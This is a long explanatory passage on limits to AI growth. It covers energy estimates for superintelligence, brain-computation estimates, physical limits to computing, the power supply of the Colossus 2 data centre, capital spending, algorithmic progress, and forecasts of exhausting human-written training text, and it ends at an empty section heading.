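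Forethought estimates that the number of robots might at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. One of its methods starts from American manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment. If all that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in roughly two years, and better management by AI might reduce this to one. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure from tables of what American industries buy from one another. It assumes full automation but no other technical progress, and allows for resource depletion and construction delays. If people saved a moderate share of the output and consumed the rest, doubling would take about two years.

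If an economy doubled its resource use every year, g would be 0.69, and a stock worth 1,000 years of present use would last nine and a half years. Forethought expects energy, rather than materials, to be the main constraint, since material shortages have never capped economic growth before and a capable machine can consist largely of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, as the human body does. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If robots could too, 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 100 trillion of them, which is roughly a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far, or 30 doublings.

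The historical reply is weaker than it looks because past economies took decades to double, which gave them decades to find substitutes. Some aerospace manufacturers start with 20 kilograms of metal for every kilogram in the finished part. Even if they eliminated all that waste, an economy that doubled every year would use up the savings in just over four years. Mines are also slow to open. In 2021 the International Energy Agency estimated that they took more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to first production. Robots could speed up the digging, but disputes over land ownership might still take as long.

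Energy limits how fast an economy can grow as well as how large it can get. If a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, a solar-powered economy can't double in less than about eight months, even if it uses all its power to make panels. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raises a different problem, that demand for energy and raw materials would push up prices throughout the economy. It probably would, and high prices would slow growth. But they would also give people a reason to look for substitutes, the process Simon described.

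None of this makes an industrial explosion impossible. Resource limits could stretch a doubling time of one year to three or five, and the result would still be unlike anything in economic history. These limits also apply much more strongly to robots and factories than to ideas. A better algorithm can make the same chips do more, so AI systems could keep getting more capable for some time without industrial growth.

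Delays would be more dangerous than shortages in such an economy. A steel shortage raises prices immediately, but some pollution does its damage decades later. If emissions doubled every five years and their harm took 20 years to appear, they would reach 16 times the harmful level before anyone saw the harm. People who responded only to visible damage would act too late, however ingenious they were. AI's benefits may also arrive after its harms. *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Sterman and Turliuk, 2026) proposes a way to weigh the emissions that AI causes against those it helps the rest of the economy avoid, accounting for such delays and for the extra economic growth that AI might bring.

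## The estimate that superintelligence would need too much energy

Energy could also limit AI more directly, if a superintelligent machine needed more power than anyone could supply. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argue that a machine built on present kinds of hardware would need vastly more. In a preprint, they called this a "hard limit" that will prevent superintelligence, but in the published version they say only that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. They do not think it is impossible in principle, and they suggest that machines built more like living tissue might achieve it.

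### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan name their formula the Erasi equation, for the Energy Requirement of Artificial SuperIntelligence:

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

In this estimate, E_brain is the power one human brain uses, 12 watts. The factor f, set at 2.7 × 10^13, is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same work. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, 8 billion. The last term, s, is the factor by which the machine has to exceed that combined intelligence. It is set at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

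The product is 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2 per cent of the Sun's output and more than six trillion times US generating capacity. If the machine has to beat only one person, G is 1 and the result is 9.7 × 10^14 watts, still about 800 times US capacity.

The single-brain result is so large because of f, which Stiefel and Coggan took from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. The project's supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons, and it took more than eight hours to simulate one second of their activity. Stiefel and Coggan multiplied the power by 10,000 to match the number of neurons in a human brain, which gave 2.7 gigawatts. They divided this by 12 watts to get a factor of 9 × 10^8, then multiplied by 30,000 because the simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than a living brain.

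Because of a division error, both of the paper's results are four times too high. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2.25 × 10^8. The error hardly matters, since the lower result would still be about 200 times American capacity after correction. The 12-watt figure has no effect on the results, because the calculation divides by it to get f and then multiplies by it again. With the error corrected, the first two terms together come to about 8 × 10^13 watts, which is the power needed to simulate one human brain at its natural speed. The Erasi equation therefore estimates the power needed to simulate 24 billion brains.

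### Simulating a brain and doing its work

The result holds only if a machine as intelligent as a person has to do about as much computing as a detailed simulation of that person's brain tissue. Stiefel and Coggan agree that nobody has to copy the biology exactly, but they argue that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out" anyway. They say that leaving out the detail might save a factor of a thousand, which would not be nearly enough. They compare thinking to pulling a cart, which takes the same work over a given distance whether an ox or a car pulls it.

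This comparison assumes the point in dispute. Moving the cart takes a minimum amount of work, set by its weight and the friction of the road, but nobody knows of a similar minimum for proving a theorem. The physicist Lawrence Krauss made an earlier version of the argument, estimating that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg (2016) raised this objection to it in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, arguing that it is a mistake to assume that a person and a machine need the same energy for the same task.

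One of his examples is adding a thousand numbers, which takes a person about an hour and a computer a few microseconds. In an hour, a 12-watt brain uses about 43,000 joules. A 150-watt laptop processor that finishes in ten microseconds uses 0.0015 joules, nearly thirty million times less. By Stiefel and Coggan's method of estimating, a simulation of a brain doing the sum would use as much energy as the whole world uses in about four hours.

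Stiefel and Coggan accept that computers play chess at a superhuman level, but they do not count successes in narrow domains. They point out that chess is a formal game, very different from dealing with the physical world. They may be right that general intelligence has no shortcut as good as the one for addition. But their main reason is that clever algorithms are never robust, flexible or adaptable, and they give little evidence for this claim.

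A detailed simulation may also do a lot of unnecessary work. A neuron has to feed and repair itself, and a simulation of its molecules may reproduce much of this whether or not it contributes to thinking. Even for a neuron's electrical behaviour, the amount of computation depends heavily on the choice of model. Sandberg notes that a standard model of the currents through the cell's membrane takes about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, while a simpler one that may be good enough takes 13.

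The values of G and s don't fit together well either. The threefold margin comes from comparing one human brain with one chimpanzee brain. If that is the right comparison, the machine should need the equivalent of three human brains, not three times everyone's. Stiefel and Coggan reply that groups solve problems that individuals can't, which is true, but a superintelligence only has to beat the best individuals, not match the combined thinking of eight billion people.

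### How much of the brain's work is useful

A better estimate would start from the amount of computation needed to do what the brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried to estimate this for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and consulted more than 30 experts. One of his methods was to estimate the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms just closely enough to reproduce its performance. Another was to take a part of the brain whose function machines can already approximate, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole brain. A third used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit.

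Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible and put the probability that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10 per cent. The Blue Brain simulation, scaled up to a human brain running at its natural speed, would need about 4 × 10^23, some 400 million times Carlsmith's central figure.

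Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that draws 700 watts, can do about 10^15 operations per second, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). The usual figure for the brain's power use is about 20 watts. If the brain also does 10^15 operations per second, which is Carlsmith's central estimate, it is about 35 times as energy-efficient as the chip.

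| Calculation assumed to match one brain | FLOP per second | Power on H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of Carlsmith's plausible range | 10^13 | 7 watts |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 | 700 watts |
| High end of his plausible range | 10^17 | 70 kilowatts |
| Level he thought very likely to be enough | 10^21 | 700 megawatts |
| Blue Brain simulation, scaled up | 4 × 10^23 | 300 gigawatts |

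The last row is lower than Stiefel and Coggan's figure because an H100 does about 260 times as many operations per joule as the computer in their example, partly by calculating less precisely.

With 700 watts per brain, the Erasi equation gives very different answers. A machine that had to beat one person by a factor of three would need 2.1 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. Beating all eight billion people by the same factor would take about 17 terawatts. That is enormous, but it is less than the world's present energy use, which *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts at about 20 terawatts.

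The brain figure is very uncertain, so a kettle's worth of power may not be enough. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warns that neuroscientists have no consensus and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low numbers. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP per second for running a copy of a human brain. At the top of that range, running one brain on H100 chips would take about four times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But the high figures assume that the copy has to include very fine biological detail, which a machine may not need in order to perform as well as a person.

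Memory could also increase the energy required. Sharma estimates that a brain stores about 10^15 bytes, as much as the built-in memory of 12,500 H100s, which would draw nearly 9 megawatts at full power. Training a system also takes far more calculation than using it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, training a program to classify images took about a billion times as much calculation as using it to classify one.

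### Landauer's principle and the efficiency of chips

Physics sets a minimum energy for some steps in a computation, such as erasing a bit, which removes the record of whether the bit was a 0 or a 1. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why this requires energy. At the level of individual particles, the laws of physics never turn two different states into the same one, so the erased information must end up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so 20 watts could power about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

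Today's chips use far more energy than this limit requires. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation, enough to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum.

Ho and colleagues estimated how much of this gap ordinary chip technology could close. Most of the energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them. A transistor needs perhaps ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably, and even a very simple calculation takes at least 30 switches. Ho and colleagues chose a plausible range for each such quantity, then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and calculated the resulting efficiency. Their central estimate is that chips can become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of five either way.

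With a 200-fold improvement, 10^15 operations per second would take about 3.5 watts, less than a brain uses. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the efficiency of this type of chip. At that rate, the improvement would take about 21 years. Krauss had assumed a doubling every three years, which Sandberg corrected to 1.57 years, but the later figure is closer to Krauss's.

Other technologies might reduce energy use further. Transmitting data probably accounts for most of the energy. By Ho and colleagues' figures, sending one bit across a chip takes about four times as much energy as a 16-bit operation. Optical computing could therefore save energy, although Stiefel and Coggan dismiss it partly because it would improve transmission and not computation. Landauer's minimum also applies only to steps that lose information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer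 could in principle do any calculation without such steps. Stiefel and Coggan doubt that this reversible computing could ever be fast enough, and engineers have found it very hard to build into ordinary chips.

### Bremermann's and Lloyd's limits

Even a computer that wasted no energy could not be infinitely fast. In *Optimization through evolution and recombination*, Bremermann (1962) conjectured that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. Critics objected that he had misinterpreted the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics.

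Lloyd derived a similar limit on a firmer basis. A physical system's energy E limits how quickly it can change from one distinguishable state to another, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules (E = mc²), which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each has less energy and runs more slowly.

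*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues for limits tighter than Lloyd's, by a factor of a thousand for parallel calculations and a billion for serial ones. Even the tightest of these would let a kilogram of matter compute at more than 10^26 times the speed that Carlsmith thought would probably match a brain. But a computer at Lloyd's limit would have to use all the energy in its own mass, and Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach that limit.

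### A distant limit and the cost of approaching it

Physics therefore rules out "unbounded" AI only if "unbounded" means having no limit at all. The limit could still be far above the human level, since the brain runs on about 20 watts and there is no physical reason to think that evolution produced the most intelligence possible with that much power.

Even if the ultimate limit on AI is distant, AI could still meet a nearer one in the next decade or two, because getting closer to the distant limit may be too difficult. Light travels about a million times as fast as an airliner, yet airliners are no faster than they were in the 1960s, largely because flying faster burns too much fuel.

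The energy needed to train the largest models is already rising steeply. Sharma estimates that a leading training run in 2026 takes about 3 × 10^26 operations and 83 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 16,000 human brains use in their first thirty years. The developer uses this energy only once for each model, but the largest runs have been growing about 3.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2035 without any gain in efficiency, a single run would take about 6,700 terawatt-hours, 16 times what all the world's data centres used in 2024. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, a run would still take about 670 terawatt-hours. The growth in training runs will therefore probably have to slow unless chips improve much faster than they have so far.

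This argument from energy is better than the Erasi equation because it concerns the price of the next improvement. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a version of it, claiming that AI already uses exponentially more energy for very small gains. If so, developers should eventually find that the gains are no longer worth the cost of the electricity. In 2023, though, electricity was a fairly small part of their costs. Ho and colleagues calculated that running an H100 for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of the chip's price.

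## Colossus 2 and the supply of power, chips and money

Electricity may be a small part of what AI costs, but a developer still has to get it to the site. Elon Musk's company xAI had this problem in Memphis, Tennessee, when it built Colossus 2, which in September 2026 was the largest AI data centre in operation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images, permits and company filings, estimates in its profile *Colossus 2* that the computing equipment draws up to 946 megawatts and that the site cost $35.8 billion. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

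Colossus 2 has at least 440,000 Nvidia GB200 and GB300 processors, which together are about as fast as 1.1 million H100s. Builders started clearing land at the end of February 2025. The first 239 megawatts of equipment were running by October 2025, and the full 946 megawatts by mid-June 2026. SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026, trains its chatbot Grok there and shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

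Colossus 2 has been built much more slowly than announced. In January 2026 Musk said that it was operating at 1 gigawatt and would reach 1.5 by April, as Infobae reported in *El nuevo centro de datos de Elon Musk consume más energía* (2026). Epoch AI still estimates 239 megawatts for that January, and now expects the site to reach 1.5 gigawatts in February 2027. Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* also forecast too much computing capacity for 2026, the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, which is about a quarter more than the site has.

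### Gas turbines in Southaven

xAI could build this fast because it didn't wait for the grid. It put portable gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let portable equipment run for up to a year without an air permit. Gaffney (2026), in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, reports that the regulators counted 69 temporary turbines by July 2026, more than double the number the company had acknowledged. Their capacity of about 1,775 megawatts rivalled that of the state's largest power plants. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional utility, connected Colossus 2 to its grid only around the end of November, more than a year after the first chips started running. Musk says the connection will add almost a gigawatt, but the utility has not confirmed the figure, according to Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects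 SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*.

People in Southaven complain of a constant drone like an aeroplane's, and a $7 million sound wall has done little to muffle it. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act. The NAACP estimates in its complaint that 27 of the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, a figure the court has not tested. The Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security. She refused, and at the end of October she also rejected the company's argument that its turbines were "mobile" and therefore exempt, as The Vanguard USA reported in *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). SpaceX has reportedly agreed to remove the temporary turbines while it builds a permanent 1.2-gigawatt gas plant. The opposition has cost the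 company money and may cost it more, but it hasn't yet stopped the data centre.

Colossus 2 has since lost first place in power capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first in November with about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 was second, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was third with 824. Epoch expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of these three is uncertain. Epoch still ranked Colossus 2 first by computing capacity that month.

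### Why the trend in power must bend

Colossus 2 continues a trend of rapid growth. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 systems and fitted trends to those that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Between 2019 and March 2025, the performance of these systems grew 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips per system and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Their power needs doubled every year, and the cost of their hardware grew 1.9-fold. Pilz and colleagues extended these trends to 2030 and concluded that power would probably be the main constraint.

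| | Trend for June 2026 | Colossus 2, June 2026 | Trend for June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 600 megawatts | 946 megawatts | 9 gigawatts |
| Capacity in H100s | 500,000 | 1.1 million | 20 million |
| Cost | $14 billion | $35.8 billion | $200 billion |

Colossus 2 was therefore ahead of the trend. Its lead in power is larger than the table shows, since Epoch's figure leaves out cooling and the trend includes it. The costs are harder to compare because Pilz and colleagues counted only hardware.

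The trend can't continue for very long. Twelve more doublings from 946 megawatts would take a single site to about 3.9 terawatts by 2038, more than the roughly 3.5 terawatts that all the world's power stations together produce on average. At Colossus 2's price per megawatt, the site would cost about $147 trillion, more than the world's annual economic output.

The yearly doubling of the largest site's power use would have to slow some years earlier. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 for 2030, about 3 per cent of world demand, which means growth of about 14 per cent a year from 2025. Colossus 2 would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours in a year at full power. If the largest site's use kept doubling every year while the total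 grew by 14 per cent a year, that site would use as much as all data centres combined in seven to eight years.

The growth of the largest computing sites already shows signs of a pause. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but it expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If that trend continued, the record would grow more than fourfold in the 15 months from July 2026. The pause looks more like a gap between building projects than a limit, since Epoch expects a return to the trend around the end of 2027, when two much larger sites are due to open. But Epoch says its projected dates are more likely to move later than earlier.

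A limit on one site does not necessarily limit a model, because companies can divide a training run between several sites, as Google and OpenAI reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5. Pilz and colleagues expect this to become more common as power becomes scarce. It helps with local power shortages, but companies still need to find enough power in total.

### Waiting for equipment and connections

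Power is scarce mainly because it takes so long to get. Gaffney cites an estimate that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. For a site like Colossus 2, that would be roughly $10 billion a year, over a quarter of what the site cost to build. If the alternative is a year's delay, a company expecting that much revenue has good reason to pay for expensive temporary power, and some reason to risk a lawsuit.

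But bypassing the grid works less well as more data centers do it. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plants reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the largest proposals are now campuses of several gigawatts that would run their own power plants off the grid. These plants need turbines, and the wait for some large gas turbines is already more than five years, according to an Oak Ridge report that The Vanguard USA cites. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists transformers, transmission lines, grid connections, memory chips and advanced chip packaging among the bottlenecks. Because of these bottlenecks, the IEA has kept its projection for 2030 close to the one it made in 2025, despite faster growth in the use of AI.

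By August 2026, developers in Texas had asked to connect projects with a total demand of about 474 gigawatts to the grid, according to Walton (2026), *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. The highest demand the grid has ever met is a little over 90 gigawatts. The governor ordered an audit of the data centres in the queue, and the grid operator stopped approving connections for those of 75 megawatts or more. A second pause, on environmental permits, followed in September and ended in November. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that the grid operator had lifted the pause on connections. The state's incoming governor has promised a moratorium on data centres, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

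The figure of 474 gigawatts is far more than anyone will build, because it counts requests rather than approved projects. When the grid operator sorted the queue in September, it put projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302.2 gigawatts from its first review. The shortage of power is still real, because the top tier alone would draw as much as about 70 sites like Colossus 2 and add nearly three quarters to the state's record demand.

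The supply of chips is also limited, partly by memory. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. Newer processors also need more of it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while a B300, the chip inside the GB300, has 288. Demand for memory can therefore more than triple without any increase in the number of processors. New memory factories take years to build, and earlier booms ended in gluts, which gives manufacturers reason to expand cautiously.

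Pilz and colleagues were less worried about the supply of processors. They calculated that the two million chips in a leading 2030 system would be between 1 and 27 per cent of that year's production. Twenty-seven per cent would be a large share for one site, and other companies will want chips too.

In August 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI examined in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* whether power, chips, data or delays in communication between chips would stop training runs from growing. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power was the tightest limit. They expected single campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by then. Companies reached the bottom of that range in 2026, and Epoch expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach about 2.3 gigawatts of computing equipment in 2028.

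The forecast has therefore held up well on power. It's harder to say whether training runs have grown as predicted. If runs grow fourfold a year and reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, the largest run in 2026 should use about 8 × 10^26. Sharma estimates that a leading run uses 3 × 10^26, somewhat below that, but developers rarely publish such figures. They may also be using more of their chips to serve customers and run experiments.

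### The bill compared with railways and telecoms

The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks* reports that the capital spending of five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and was set to grow by 75 per cent in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that those four companies together plan to spend 77 per cent more than in 2025.

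That is about 2.3 per cent of America's GDP of roughly $32 trillion. This figure overstates AI's share a little, because some of the money goes abroad and some pays for warehouses and ordinary computing. American telecoms companies invested a little over 1 per cent of GDP at the height of their boom around 2000. British railway investment reached about 7 per cent of GDP in 1847, according to Andrew Odlyzko, a historian of technology bubbles. Relative to the economy, the AI boom is already larger than the telecoms boom but about a third the size of the railway boom.

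Spending would soon exceed that of the railway boom as a share of GDP if it kept growing at its present rate. Two more years of 77 per cent growth would bring it to around 6.5 per cent of American GDP in 2028. That is possible, since societies have invested that much in a new technology before, but a third such year would take it to about 11 per cent. Growth will very probably have to slow before the end of the decade, even if every turbine and transformer arrives on time.

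Many British investors lost heavily when the railway boom ended, but trains could run on the same lines for a century. AI chips are out of date after perhaps five years, so an AI company must keep spending just to maintain its capacity, and it can do so only if customers pay enough. If they don't, computing capacity could shrink much faster than the railway network did.

### More from the same power

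AI would still improve if power and spending grew more slowly, because developers also find ways to do more with the same chips. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues compared models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, training becomes nearly three times as efficient each year. Other estimates go up to about six times, and all are very uncertain because researchers have to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger models and better data.

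The effect of a halt in power growth can be estimated from effective compute, which is the compute of a training run multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. The estimate assumes that a model's ability rises by the same amount whenever effective compute grows by the same factor. The compute of the largest runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, effective compute has grown 13.5-fold a year. If power stopped growing, chips would still do more with each watt. Pilz and colleagues put that gain at 1.34-fold a year, so with the same gain from algorithms, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year. Progress would continue at ln 4.0/ln 13.5, or about 53 per cent, of its former pace.

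| | Yearly growth in effective compute | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 13.5-fold | 100% |
| Fixed power, algorithms improve 3-fold | 4.0-fold | 53% |
| Fixed power, algorithms improve 1.5-fold | 2.0-fold | 27% |
| Fixed power, algorithms do not improve | 1.3-fold | 11% |

If algorithms have been improving sixfold a year and continue to do so, the figure for fixed power is 63 per cent. The third row matters most to sceptics, because algorithms might improve more slowly once compute stops growing.

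Some evidence suggests that they would. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested many of the period's innovations on small models and could explain only a small part of the gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. Most of the rest came from the change to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute. On this account, part of the apparent gain from better algorithms came from building larger models, and it would shrink if the models stopped growing. Developers also need compute to find improvements, since a method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one.

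On the other side, developers have repeatedly released small models that match much larger ones from a year or two before. But they often train the small models on the output of large ones, so these gains may depend on scale too. Algorithms would probably keep improving at fixed power, though by less than threefold a year. Progress would then run at between a quarter and half of its recent pace.

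In a 2026 discussion of his essays on AI and compute, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One reason is the compute needed for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for correct solutions. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he estimated from OpenAI's published charts that using about 10,000 times as much compute at this stage improves a model as much as letting it write 100 times as much before it answers. Scaling up this stage was cheap while it was a tiny part of training, but each further increase adds heavily to the total cost once the stage uses as much compute as the main phase.

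Ord's estimate relies on a few charts from one company, and a better training method could change it. Still, his forecast requires only that each improvement cost more than the last while budgets grow more slowly, not that power or money run out. If Epoch's construction dates hold, much larger sites will open around the end of 2027, so a slowdown that continued through 2028 would be considerably better evidence for his view than one confined to 2027.

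## The forecast that human-written text would run out

Language models have learned mostly from text that people put on the web for other reasons. A company that runs short of power can build a power station, but it can do little to make people write more. *Will we run out of ML data?*, by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI (2022), forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026, most probably in 2024.

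Two years later, in *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised the group's forecast to a central estimate of 2028, with an 80 per cent range of 2026 to 2032. The first forecast had counted about 10 trillion tokens of good text, assuming it was roughly half scraped web pages and half curated material such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than curated text, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. They also found that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The stock grew because people learned to use lower-grade material, as Simon argued happens with ore.

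### Counting the stock

The revised estimate starts with Google's index, which Villalobos and colleagues put at about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, the group arrives at a central estimate of 510 trillion.

Much of this text is junk, but experiments with filtering suggested that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of it without making their models noticeably worse. Training on the usable part repeatedly can then have the same effect as training on up to five times as much text. If a fifth is usable and repetition triples its effective size, the stock comes to about 300 trillion tokens. This is the published estimate, with a 90 per cent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

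The largest known training sets of 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a set of 10 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. The wide range for the stock has a limited effect on the forecast, because a stock three times as large would last only 15 months longer.

The group estimates that social-media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of additional text, but training on private messages would violate people's privacy, and rival companies control the data. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Companies could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That expense no longer seems impossible, since four technology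 companies plan to spend $725 billion in 2026, but people typing nonstop at that pace would probably not write much worth reading.

The shortage is worse in some languages than in others. Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). If that share holds for the indexed web, the indexed web contains about 7 trillion tokens of Chinese text before filtering, less than half of what Meta used to train Llama 3. This comparison overstates the handicap, because models can apply some of what they learn in one language to another.

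### The link between data and compute

The amount of text a developer needs depends on the compute available. Training a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. For each parameter, reading one token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that, for a given amount of compute, a model does best with about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives

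C = 0.3 × D², or D = √(C/0.3)

where C is the compute. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, somewhat above Sharma's estimate for a leading run in 2026, therefore calls for about 41 trillion tokens. Using 300 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, or 54 times as much. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is two and a half years away.

Companies often depart from the ratio of 20. A smaller model costs less to run, so a company that expects many customers may "overtrain" one, training it on more text than the rule recommends. The supply of text then runs out at a lower level of compute.

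| Tokens per parameter | Compute that uses 300 trillion tokens | Time to get there from 5 × 10^26 FLOP, at fivefold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (best for a given compute) | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 5.4 × 10^27 | 1.5 years |
| 200 (roughly the larger Llama 3) | 2.7 × 10^27 | 1 year |
| 2,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 | already passed |

The largest models are usually near the top of the table, because overtraining them is so expensive.

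Using all the text would not stop progress. Developers could train larger models on the same text, which Villalobos and colleagues think could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off. In 2022 they gave only about a 20 per cent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, and in 2024 they expected efforts to get round the shortage to succeed. Public discussion has often been less careful. The largest training sets that companies have described contain only a fraction of the usable web, yet TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* quotes Elon Musk as saying that AI developers have "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge". His claim may be nearly true of well-known books and encyclopaedias.

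### Reading the same text again

The first way round the shortage was to train models on the same text more than once. Research from 2023 suggested that a model trained on a text four times learns almost as much as one trained once on four times as much fresh text. With too many repetitions, however, a model starts to memorise the wording instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text, a problem called overfitting.

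Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, describe a recent formula for the trade-off:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

Here L is the model's prediction error on new text, U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of times the model reads them. The other letters, apart from N, are constants that researchers fit to experiments. E is the error that no amount of training would remove. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it reads more. The last term, the penalty for overfitting, is zero for a single reading and grows with every repetition, especially if the model is large and the text is short.

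In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how much a developer could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. With the usual methods, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. They then applied two old remedies. The first was weight decay, which makes memorising harder by pulling the model's parameters towards zero. Their largest models needed over 30 times the usual amount of weight decay. The second was to train several models separately and average their predictions. Together, the remedies did as well as the usual methods, which already included repeating the text, would have done with about five times as much text.

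Five times as much text supports 25 times as much compute under the square rule, enough for two more years of fivefold annual growth. But Kim and colleagues worked mainly with 200 million tokens, less than a millionth of the estimated stock, and they estimated the fivefold gain by extrapolating to unlimited compute. Baron and colleagues found in October 2026 that similar methods kept improving a model at compute budgets where an earlier recipe had begun to make it worse, but they used only 100 million tokens. If leading developers have tested these methods at full scale, they have not published the results.

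### Text written by machines

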